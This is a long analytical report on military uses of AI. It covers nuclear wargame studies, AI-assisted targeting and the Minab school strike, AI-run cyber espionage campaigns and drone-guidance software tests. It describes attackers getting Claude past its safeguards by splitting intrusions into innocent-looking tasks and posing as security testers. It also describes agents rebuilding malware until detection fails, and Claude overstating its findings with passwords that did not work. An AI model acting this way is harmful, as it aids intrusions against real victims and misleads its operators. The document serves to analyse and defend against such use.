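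Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six seats in games without a deadline, and in all eight in games with one. Payne treats this as a warning for safety testing, since a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be in another. But the design also allows a less alarming reading. Payne acknowledges that the deadline was part of the scenario, so its effect can't be separated from the rest of the story. Also, unlike a real leader with a country to protect, a player about to lose on the last turn of a game has nothing left to protect.

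Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, found far less nuclear use. They put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers, and either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent, depending on the model. Scale AI sells the planning system that misled the team at the War College, so it has a commercial interest in how people see such models, though it published the scenarios and answers for others to check.

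Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from how nuclear use is counted. Payne reports the share of games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, and his games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 27 percent of such games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of the games, in which each side reacts to the other and one side has to win.

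*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with student teams given the same briefings and choices in four crisis simulations. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation was not unique to the models. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Guessing among the three to six options per question would give 17 to 33 percent, so by then the models' choices no longer predicted the students'. Students may not choose as military commanders would, and nobody knows whether the students or the models chose better.

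Models' recommendations also depend on wording and language. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that all eight models it tested escalated more when the prompt stressed coercion, and that an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

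These games cannot show what a government would do with a model's advice, because no adviser, general or ally can intervene before the model's choice becomes an action. They are better evidence of how a model would play the enemy in a staff's wargame, because the task is similar. In Jensen and colleagues' test, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they played North Korea, and in 10 percent when they played the United States. The difference may reflect real differences in doctrine or a stereotype from the training data, and the test results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

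The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff that asks only once what the enemy will do sees just one of several possible answers. Asking five times takes a few more minutes, and where the answers differ, the staff has found an enemy move worth wargaming further.

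## Choosing and approving targets

An air campaign plan needs a list of targets. The US military calls a target "deliberate" if it selects the target in advance and keeps a file on it, sometimes for years. Deliberate targets go through the joint targeting cycle, which is much slower than the kill chain for targets that turn up at short notice.

### From nomination to assessment

Suppose an analyst believes that an enemy missile unit keeps its launchers in a compound. To nominate the compound as a target, the analyst opens a file with its coordinates, photographs, and an explanation of why destroying it would hurt the enemy. This takes a lot of reading, and a language model can search old reports for mentions of the compound and draft the explanation. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Claude scanned and summarised documents for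 Maven, and that Maven can suggest targets.

Other people then check the file to see whether the launchers are still there, whether the coordinates point to the right building, and whether a clinic or school stands nearby. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. No public account clearly places a language model in this step, although comparing a file with newer reports is the kind of reading they do well.

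Next, the staff ranks the targets by how much they matter to the commander's plan. According to US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons. A ranking can have a large effect without anyone noticing. If the staff has 300 target files but only enough aircraft for 100 strikes, the commander may never look at the bottom 200.

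Matching a weapon to the compound is mostly a calculation of blast, angle of attack, fuel and distance to neighbouring houses. A language model adds little here beyond explaining the result. A military lawyer then asks whether the compound is a lawful target, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. A model could draft the legal memorandum, but the lawyer's answer depends on the facts in the file. If the file wrongly describes a school as a barracks, a lawyer who applies the law correctly may still approve the strike.

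A commander approves the target. CSET quotes a March 2026 statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. After the strike, analysts compare images and reports to judge the damage. Only this step can show whether the earlier ones went wrong, and the US military has been cutting back on it. The Intercept (2026) reports that CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm has shrunk from ten people to one.

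### Twenty people and two thousand

The dates show that language models had no part in the 18th Airborne Corps' efficiency gain, from 2,000 people to 20. The remaining question is how much the older software achieved.

Maven probably helped more by putting the map, the sensor data and the available weapons on one screen, so that a small team no longer had to telephone around for them, than by recognizing objects in images. Military Times cites data published in 2024 in which Maven's object recognition was about 60 percent accurate, against 84 percent for human analysts.

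The figure also counts only the people in the targeting cell. Albergotti describes thousands of others who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists before a war. If 3,000 such people supported both the old cell and the new one, the total would have fallen from 5,000 to 3,020, a saving of 40 percent. The real number of supporting staff is not public, but any realistic number makes the saving much smaller than 99 percent.

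An exercise is also a poor test of whether the targets were the right ones, because its organisers write the scenario and know what stands at each set of coordinates. In a war, the cell has to rely on a database that may be wrong. Twenty people who work through a target list a hundred times more efficiently will also reach any mistakes in it sooner.

### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. The Wall Street Journal reported that CENTCOM had used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). Hours before the attack, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

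The timing gives some idea of how much Claude added at that point. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon had cleared only one supplier of frontier models for its most highly classified networks until May, when it cleared seven more. In February, therefore, the alternative to Claude on those networks was no frontier model. By September, if Emil Michael is right, ChatGPT and Grok had replaced it without loss.

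Accounts differ on what Claude did with targets. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic said that the military used Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up lists of targets. That source had an obvious reason to distance the company from the strikes. But both accounts could be accurate if Maven produced the list and Claude summarised the reports behind it, since "target identification" could describe either job.

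Most of the first day's targets appear to have come from existing files. CENTCOM had maintained a list of Iranian targets for decades, and the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Cooper announced 5,500 targets on 11 March, the twelfth day, and the Pentagon counted 13,000 after 38 days. The pace fell from about 1,000 on the first day to an average of about 460 a day over the first twelve days, and about 290 a day after that. If software had been finding most of the targets during the war, the pace would more likely have held steady or risen as new data came in.

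The totals may not count separate targets. Kane and Chaudhry describe the 13,000 as strikes, and Cooper told senators in May that the campaign had used 13,629 munitions. If the 13,000 were separate targets, that would be barely more than one weapon for each, and the military often uses several.

Kane and Chaudhry also cite Manson's book on Project Maven, which reports that the system can handle up to 5,000 targets a day. If so, the campaign's average of about 340 a day used about 7 percent of Maven's capacity. Weapons, aircraft or the supply of worthwhile targets must then have limited the pace for most of the war, and a faster language model would not have changed it. Cooper said that AI tools could "turn processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". That may well be true of particular searches, but he did not name the processes.

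The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) says the details of Claude's use are not public, and infers from earlier operations that staff accessed it through Maven. The Pentagon has not said how many target files contained text that Claude wrote, whether the model ever proposed a target that was not already on a list, or how often officers rejected its output. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked in March how far the military had relied on AI in the strikes.

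### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during classes. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Other reports put the total at 175 or more. President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might have led to the mistake.

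The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound. It had once been part of the compound, but a wall had separated the two for about a decade. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps the database used for US target lists, still recorded the school building as part of the compound.

An analyst remarked in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, according to press reports cited in a July letter from 25 senators to Defense Secretary Hegseth and Admiral Cooper (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). The analyst entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. The Decoder links the failure to the DIA's delayed move from an old target database to a newer one.

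Officials had another chance to catch the mistake just before the war. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed warnings that some of the intelligence was years old, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The military's preliminary inquiry and several independent news reports agree that the data was old. The role of AI is much less clear. In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They pointed out that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that an internet search would have found the school. A Reuters scan of Iranian business listings did find it. Lawfare argues that the problem is how the Defense Department selects targets, whether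 or not that process includes AI.

In October, however, Bloomberg reported on the unpublished investigation. According to Crust News's summary of that story, the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and "an overreliance on AI". Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. This account deserves more weight than Albergotti's because it is later and appears to draw on the finished findings. But a second-hand description of an unpublished report cannot show what the investigators meant by overreliance on AI. They may have meant reliance on image recognition that missed a change, a ranking in Maven, or a summary from Claude, or that reviewers assumed the system had already checked what they were approving.

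The evidence supports at most an indirect role for Claude. The wrong entry was in the database years before any language model reached Maven, so a staff without Claude would have had it on their list too. Claude would have added to the harm if officers skipped a check because a fluent summary reassured them, or if faster paperwork put the site into the first day's strikes before anyone could recheck it. Nobody has published evidence of either. The ignored warnings fit a different explanation, in which software correctly flagged a problem and people in a hurry overrode it.

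The legal argument does not depend on AI. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime, and that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. The law of war requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions, and an internet search is feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence breached that duty.

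### Twelve minutes each

The Pentagon's main answer to concerns about AI in targeting is that a person approves every strike. How much protection this gives depends on how long the person has to review each one. Suppose a review cell has 8 officer-hours a day. If it receives 40 target nominations, each gets 12 minutes. If better software raises the number to 400 and the cell stays the same size, each gets 1.2 minutes. If 95 percent of the nominations are correct in both cases, the number of wrong ones rises from 2 to 20.

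The review catches some of these. The number that get through is:

missed errors = nominations × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that reviewers miss

If 5 percent of nominations are wrong and officers with 12 minutes for each miss one wrong nomination in five, a cell handling 40 a day mistakenly approves 40 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.4 a day. If the cell handles 400 a day and officers with 1.2 minutes for each miss four in five, it mistakenly approves 400 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 16. Ten times as many nominations produce 40 times as many mistaken approvals, though the software is no less accurate. With reviewers this rushed, about 99.9 percent of nominations would have to be correct to bring the number back to 0.4.

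These miss rates are invented, but the comparison shows that review time has to grow with the target list. Keeping 12 minutes per nomination would take 80 officer-hours instead of 8. A large, wealthy military has enough officers for that, so if it gives its reviewers only a minute per target, it does so by choice. Even the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran would have needed only 200 officer-hours, or 25 officers working eight hours each.

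Staff reviewed the Minab site repeatedly over several years, so more time alone would not have been enough. Reviews that relied on the same database could only confirm what it contained. A second reviewer helps when they check a different source, such as a recent photograph, a street map or another agency's notes.

People may also defer to a machine's judgment over their own, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries, who identified aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the best informed.

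If the pattern holds for soldiers, it is bad news for a system whose number of users doubled between January and September 2026, because many of the new users will know only a little about AI. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the adviser in the experiment did not write paragraphs of explanation, as a language model does. Kane and Chaudhry think officers will defer more to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. This is plausible, and the War College player trusted a plan because "the machine said it was okay", but one anecdote cannot show how common the behaviour is. A proper test would give targeting officers files with known errors, some with a model's summary and some without, and count the errors they catch. No such test seems to be public.

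The closest thing to field evidence comes from Gaza. Israel's Lavender system assigns people a suspicion score based on the data it holds about them, and a related system, Gospel, recommends buildings to strike. An officer had to review Lavender's output before a strike, but the Soufan Center, citing reporting from Gaza, describes those checks as minimal despite a substantial rate of false positives. One Israeli officer told the magazine +972 in 2024 about spending roughly 20 seconds on each name. At that speed, the 8-hour cell would review 1,440 names a day. The Israeli military has disputed this account and describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence.

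According to available descriptions, Lavender uses machine learning to score people, and neither it nor Gospel needs a language model. A rule that kept language models out of targeting would therefore have left both systems unchanged. Minimal review is a policy choice, which an army can make with any tool that produces names faster than it wants to check them. Language models could still make such a policy easier to hide, because a well-written paragraph with sources looks as if someone has already checked it, so readers are less likely to question it than a bare score of 87.

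### Faster checking

The same software can speed up the checking, which is the best reply to concerns about volume. Some targeting experts hope for this after Minab. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, describes a system that would automatically compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. A language model could also search business listings, local news and analysts' old notes, in Farsi as easily as in English. It could do this for every target on the list, which no review cell has time to do. In the Minab case, the 2019 remark was a sentence in a computer file, and these models are very good at finding such sentences.

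In the example of 400 nominations, suppose an automated check flags 40 of them, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The officers spend their eight hours on those 40, at 12 minutes each, and catch four in five of the 15 errors, or 12. Eight wrong nominations get through instead of 16, with no extra staff. But that is still 20 times the 0.4 that got through when the cell had only 40 nominations, and the error rate per approved target is twice as high (about 2 percent against 1). Checking software makes a long list safer, but not as safe as a short list with careful review.

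A commander could also keep the list at 40 and use the time saved on drafting to check each target more thoroughly. The model's effect on civilians therefore depends largely on how the military uses that time. A claim that AI makes targeting more careful or less careful means little without the number of targets and the hours spent reviewing them.

The Minab case also shows that an automated check needs access to the records that might contradict the file. The 2019 remark was in a tool that the targeting database could not read, which is the same problem that holds up ammunition planning. Somebody also has to be obliged to act on the result, because the platform had apparently produced the right warning and officials went ahead anyway. A rule that no flagged target can go forward until a named officer has cleared it with new evidence would address that without a language model.

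A fall in the error rate would also be hard to detect. The Intercept reports that Cooper told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions. It calls the claim that the school was the only case of civilian harm a fiction. With so many munitions used, it is more likely that a team of one person has not looked for other cases than that there were none. If so, nobody can say whether Maven has made strikes more accurate. Amnesty International has asked investigators of the school strike to examine how AI may have been used in each step, from gathering intelligence to taking precautions. The Pentagon could learn more by examining a random sample of strikes in the same way.

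### Targeting handbooks on the US Navy

The Iran-linked user whose account Anthropic labels GTG-30005 had far less to work with, lacking Maven and, as far as we know, a decades-old target database. Claude helped the user compile handbooks containing names from photo captions, lists of ship and aircraft identifiers, and scripts for querying commercial satellite imagery. It also helped write the Python program that collected the material. Anthropic describes the result as targeting recommendations against US naval forces in the region.

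In the targeting cycle, Claude helped this user with nomination and some of the checking. A planner can learn from a handbook which ships are in the region, what they look like, and which websites show their movements. The handbook helps little with the later steps, because ships move. A destroyer travelling at 20 knots could be anywhere within 120 nautical miles of where a satellite photographed it six hours earlier, an area of about 45,000 square nautical miles. A warship can also switch off its transponder. To hit it at sea, an attacker needs a radar, a drone or another sensor that can find it again, and Claude supplied none of these.

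The handbook would be more useful against fixed targets, such as piers, fuel depots and crew housing. The personnel roster is also worrying because it could help someone approach, threaten or deceive individual sailors without knowing where a ship is.

According to Schuler's *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data* (2026), Claude automated the collection, analysis and packaging of the material. An Iranian state service with a dozen analysts would have gained little from that, but a small contractor or volunteer group might not have been able to produce the handbook without it. Anthropic links the user to Iran but does not identify the person or organisation. A contractor is a reasonable guess, because the same account was building surveillance software for Iranian state systems.

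There is no sign that anyone used the handbooks in an attack, and Anthropic did not name the ships or bases involved.

Unlike CENTCOM's work, the handbook was not, as far as we know, checked by a lawyer or second analyst before use. If Claude confused two ships or took a civilian in a photo caption for an officer, the mistake could have gone uncorrected and caused harm. A weaker actor gains proportionally more from a language model and is also less likely to check the output.

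The user also asked Claude about a way to damage ships without finding them at sea. Claude compiled known security flaws in satellite communication terminals, Cisco network equipment and industrial control products of the kind used on ships. An attacker who can reach such a terminal over the internet does not need to know the ship's position.

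## Cyber operations

In most of the uses so far, a language model writes something and a person has to act on it, by sending trucks, briefing a commander or approving a strike. A break-in to a computer network consists almost entirely of typed commands, so an AI agent can carry it out itself.

### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose an intelligence service wants the designs of a new drone. Its hackers begin with reconnaissance, finding out who works for the manufacturer and which of its systems they can reach from the internet. They then gain access to one of those systems, often with a stolen password or through a flaw the company has not fixed. That first computer rarely holds the designs, so they move through the network, collecting more passwords, until they reach one that does. They steal the files by copying them out. They also establish persistence, meaning a way to get back in if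 somebody changes the passwords. Intruders often repeat stages or take them in a different order.

A model can help a hacker in two ways. It can give advice by answering questions or writing programs that a person decides where to run. This saves time, but the hacker still has to understand the victim's network. The model can also act by running commands on that network, reading the results and choosing the next command, in which case the hacker may not need to understand the network.

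### The campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation, labelled GTG-1002, that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and believes this is the first documented cyberattack to run at scale largely without human intervention, though there may have been earlier ones that did not involve Claude.

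The operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to freely available security-testing tools. One instance of Claude divided each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate individually and handed them to other instances. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences.

| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
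| Choosing targets | Almost none | Named each target |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several networks at once | Almost none |
| Access | Found flaws and worked out how to use them | Approved the break-in |
| Movement | Collected passwords and tried them on other systems | Approved the use of stolen passwords |
| Theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | Approved what to take |
| Persistence | Created a hidden account and kept records of the attack | Probably passed the access to other teams |

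Claude acted at every stage after the choice of target, and Anthropic estimates that it did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a way in, and an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reading the findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on the review. At those rates, one operator could run 18 to 30 such jobs at once.

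That figure leaves out the work of setting up the attacks and checking the results. If people still did 10 to 20 percent of the total work, the model multiplied their labour by five to ten, which is a safer estimate. The group had to check the results because Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, although current models are much stronger than the one the group used.

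### The Russian-linked campaign of 2026

The operation Anthropic calls GTG-20006 was more directly connected to a war. The company's evidence is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic counted more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies.

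Drone technology was a recurring target. The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. They spent several days reverse engineering the software to identify the product's design, parts and suppliers, as well as a product the company had not yet announced. They also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and looked for Ukrainian officials and drone makers among the guests. Microsoft had described the hotel method in July 2026, so at least that part of the account has outside support.

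Claude worked at every stage of this campaign too. People still chose the targets, but scheduled jobs renewed stolen logins and emptied victims' cloud storage without anyone involved. In the phishing operations, the human operator intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

The most important novelty was that GTG-20006 automated the rebuilding of its tools. When a security company identifies a malicious program, it adds the program's distinguishing features to its products, which then block it for every customer. The attackers have to write a replacement, and this extra work is much of what defenders gain from detection. GTG-20006 had agents check whether security products recognised its programs, then alter and rebuild any that were recognised until they no longer were.

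If an attack program works for 20 days before defenders recognise it, and a programmer needs ten days to write a replacement, the attackers have a working tool two-thirds of the time. If an agent can write the replacement in an hour, they have one almost all the time, while the defenders' work stays the same.

Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back to defenders, but says capable attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". That qualification is justified because security products can also look for suspicious behaviour. A rebuilt program may look new but still has to copy an entire mailbox to a foreign server, and software that watches for such transfers could catch it.

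If the attribution is right, the campaign is poor evidence that models give states new abilities, because Midnight Blizzard was a capable group before language models could do this work. The group gained speed and scale that it would otherwise have needed more programmers to achieve. There is no public evidence of what Russia did with the drone material.

### 832 banned accounts

Two campaigns by skilled groups don't show how most hackers use models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American nonprofit MITRE.

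Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3 percent) used Claude to write malicious software, and almost as many used it to disguise files or information. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used it to move through a network after breaking in. So they mostly used models for advice that year, although 80 percent of the accounts used Claude Code, which can take actions itself.

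Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, which added up the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months of the year to 56 percent in the second. Attackers' use of Claude to find user accounts inside a network they had already entered rose by 8.9 percent, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent.

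Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also selected accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail, so the sample does not represent all misuse, even on Claude. The score is an uncertain measure of harm because it counts potential damage, so an account can score highly without a known victim. A modest rise in many scores can also move a large group of accounts from low to medium. The shift towards work inside networks is better evidence because it does not depend on the scoring.

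The number of techniques a hacker uses has become a poor guide to skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. That suggests a real gain for beginners, though using a technique does not mean succeeding with it. The group behind the September 2025 campaign used 30, no more than some low-risk accounts, yet received the maximum risk score of 100. It stood out because it had built software that let the model move from one stage to the next without waiting for instructions.

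### Independent tests

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the findings. The best outside check comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models attack them.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI also reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Both simulations gave the model initial access to the network and contained weaknesses for it to find.

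AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range represents the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It follows many recommended defences and has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results, which AISI published on 1 December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

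GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not previously seen models do in its ranges.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) describes important limits of the test. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the models' cyber work. Nobody was defending the network, which was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though no passwords. The results show that a model can break into a fairly well-built network without human help, but not that it could do so unnoticed.

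In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the private testing company Irregular had models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

### Success that anyone can check

The cyber range test is better evidence than anything available on staff work. In the Air Force's planning experiments, someone who may have had a stake in the answer had to judge whether a course of action was viable. In a cyber range, success depends on whether the model takes control of the protected system, which can be checked directly. AISI could also repeat the test 12 times for about $2,000 in model costs at the median price, whereas a military exercise takes months to organise and usually happens once.

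The tests also avoid the need to separate a model's contribution from its users'. No operator helped GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy, so the result came from the model and the software it ran in. For someone who could not have broken into such a network alone, the model would provide nearly all of the capability. It adds less for an intelligence service with its own experts, and measuring how much would take a controlled trial.

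Models also do this work better because they can check results quickly. When a model tries a wrong password, the login fails at once and the model can try something else. The Russian-linked group's agents could likewise rebuild a program until it passed. Errors in staff work are seldom so obvious. A mistranslated phone call reads as smoothly as a correctly translated one, and the wrong entry for the school in Minab stayed in the database for years.

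The advantage ends once the hackers have the files, because no automatic test can tell whether a stolen drone design is current, important or a decoy. Claude made this kind of error in 2025 when it presented public information as a discovery, and a person had to catch it. An intelligence service that steals ten times as much material also has ten times as much to read, so it again faces the problems of sorting and summarising intelligence.

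### Familiar weaknesses

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on defending its networks, said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks using software that lets AI agents run an intrusion (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Developers originally built such programs for security testing, but attackers combine them with cheap open-weight models or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

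The NCSC found that these agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, can work without breaks and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The attacks were noisy and easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

Anthropic partly agrees. It describes the attacks in its own cases as familiar, and says that none depended on an entirely new technique. Cheaper attacks can still do much more damage, because the number of break-ins depends on two things:

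break-ins = organisations attacked × share with a weakness the attacker can find

Suppose a group has the staff to attack 30 organisations a month, and one in ten has such a weakness. The group breaks into three. If agents let it attack 300, it breaks into 30 without any new technique. Good practice would have to cut the share of vulnerable organisations from one in ten to one in a hundred to bring the number back to three. But agents raise that share by searching more thoroughly, since they can find in minutes a forgotten password that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

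In 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 entities, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14 of them. The hacktivist ran Claude on stolen access keys and had it help develop a way to exploit a flaw in website software that nobody had documented before. The model increased the technical sophistication of the attacks as well as their scale.

Attackers can also use models to look for unknown flaws, which updates don't yet fix. A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic labels GTG-10007, two of whose operators were undergraduates, had Claude examine the software of security products and network equipment around the clock. One workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month, and the group confirmed several flaws in a security product in its own laboratory. Its members were far from beginners, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive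 hacking, but few groups of that size could have kept up such a search by hand.

The NCSC's finding therefore describes the attacks it was seeing in autumn 2026, many of them by users of cheap models, not the limit of what stronger models can do. A week later, after the Zero Energy results, the agency wrote of "a significant step up in cyber capability". KBY Technologies reports that the agency thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks. The agency also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to six months, so the agency expects models that anyone can download to have comparable abilities during 2027.

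### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In a two-week trial, AISI used frontier models to search a test version of its own research platform for configuration mistakes, and fixed several real ones. Such searches may already be improving public software. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. At that point, experts had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of these flaws.

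The companies can also give defenders their strongest tools first. Anthropic is trying to do this partly through Project Glasswing, which it has extended to about 150 more organisations. Defenders keep this advantage only until open-weight models catch up, so an organisation that takes a year to replace an old system will lose the advantage.

Defence is harder to automate than attack because mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker's agent can fail 99 times and succeed on the hundredth. Suppose a defender's agent disconnects any computer that behaves suspiciously, and each day it wrongly disconnects one healthy computer in a thousand. On a network of 10,000 computers, it would wrongly disconnect ten a day, and one of them may be running a hospital ward or a headquarters. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) also starts from the premise that defenders cannot use AI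 as attackers do. David Chismon, a senior technical officer at the agency, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defence is not yet mature.

The NCSC now wants organisations to fix internet-facing systems within hours, but a navy may not be able to update equipment on a deployed ship that quickly. This makes research into flaws in shipboard systems more worrying. Such equipment needs protection that does not depend on fast updates, such as keeping it off the public internet.

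The noise that AI agents make gives defenders their best opportunity to stop them, if someone is monitoring for it. Zero Energy included no defenders, so it could not measure how often a security team would have stopped the models before they finished. Running the same range with a defending team, some of whom also use a model, would give the first direct measure of whether attackers or defenders gain more.

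## Writing software for weapons

The Russian-linked hackers stole the software for a drone's vision system. Other people have tried to have Claude write weapons software. In September 2026 Anthropic published four such cases, along with tests of how well models do this work.

Much of the software handles guidance, navigation and control (GNC). Navigation works out where the weapon is and how fast it is moving. Guidance chooses a path from there to the target, and control adjusts the fins or motors to keep the weapon on that path. The software repeats these steps many times a second because wind pushes the weapon off course and the target may move.

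A small error in a rocket's course causes a larger miss at longer range. A rocket that flies a tenth of a degree off course lands about 17 metres from a target 10 km away, but about 3.5 km from one 2,000 km away unless something corrects its course in flight.

Few people could write such software. The author has to understand flight, noisy sensors and the programming of small computers, and some mistakes appear only when the weapon flies. Free autopilot programs keep civilian drones stable and fly them from point to point, so the author can build on existing work. The harder parts are the final approach to a moving target and flight where an enemy interferes with satellite signals.

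### Twelve launches in a simulator

In the study that also measured how well models locate people, Anthropic gave five models a written brief and a simulated four-rotor drone. Each model wrote flight software, launched the drone, and received the data an engineer would collect from a test flight, such as the flight path, sensor logs and camera pictures. It then changed its code and flew again. An attempt ended after 12 launches, or 15 in the payload-drop test. Conditions varied between launches, so a model could not succeed by memorising one flight.

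The first test copies a method that Ukrainian forces use. An operator marks a target on the screen, and the attack drone flies the last few hundred metres by itself because jamming may cut the video link. In the simulation, each launch began 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle that the simulator had already marked, and the drone had 90 seconds to hit it.

| Model | Hits, parked vehicle | Hits, moving vehicle | Hits, all nine settings | Accurate drops, moving target | Accurate drops, weaving target in gusts |
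|---|---|---|---|---|---|
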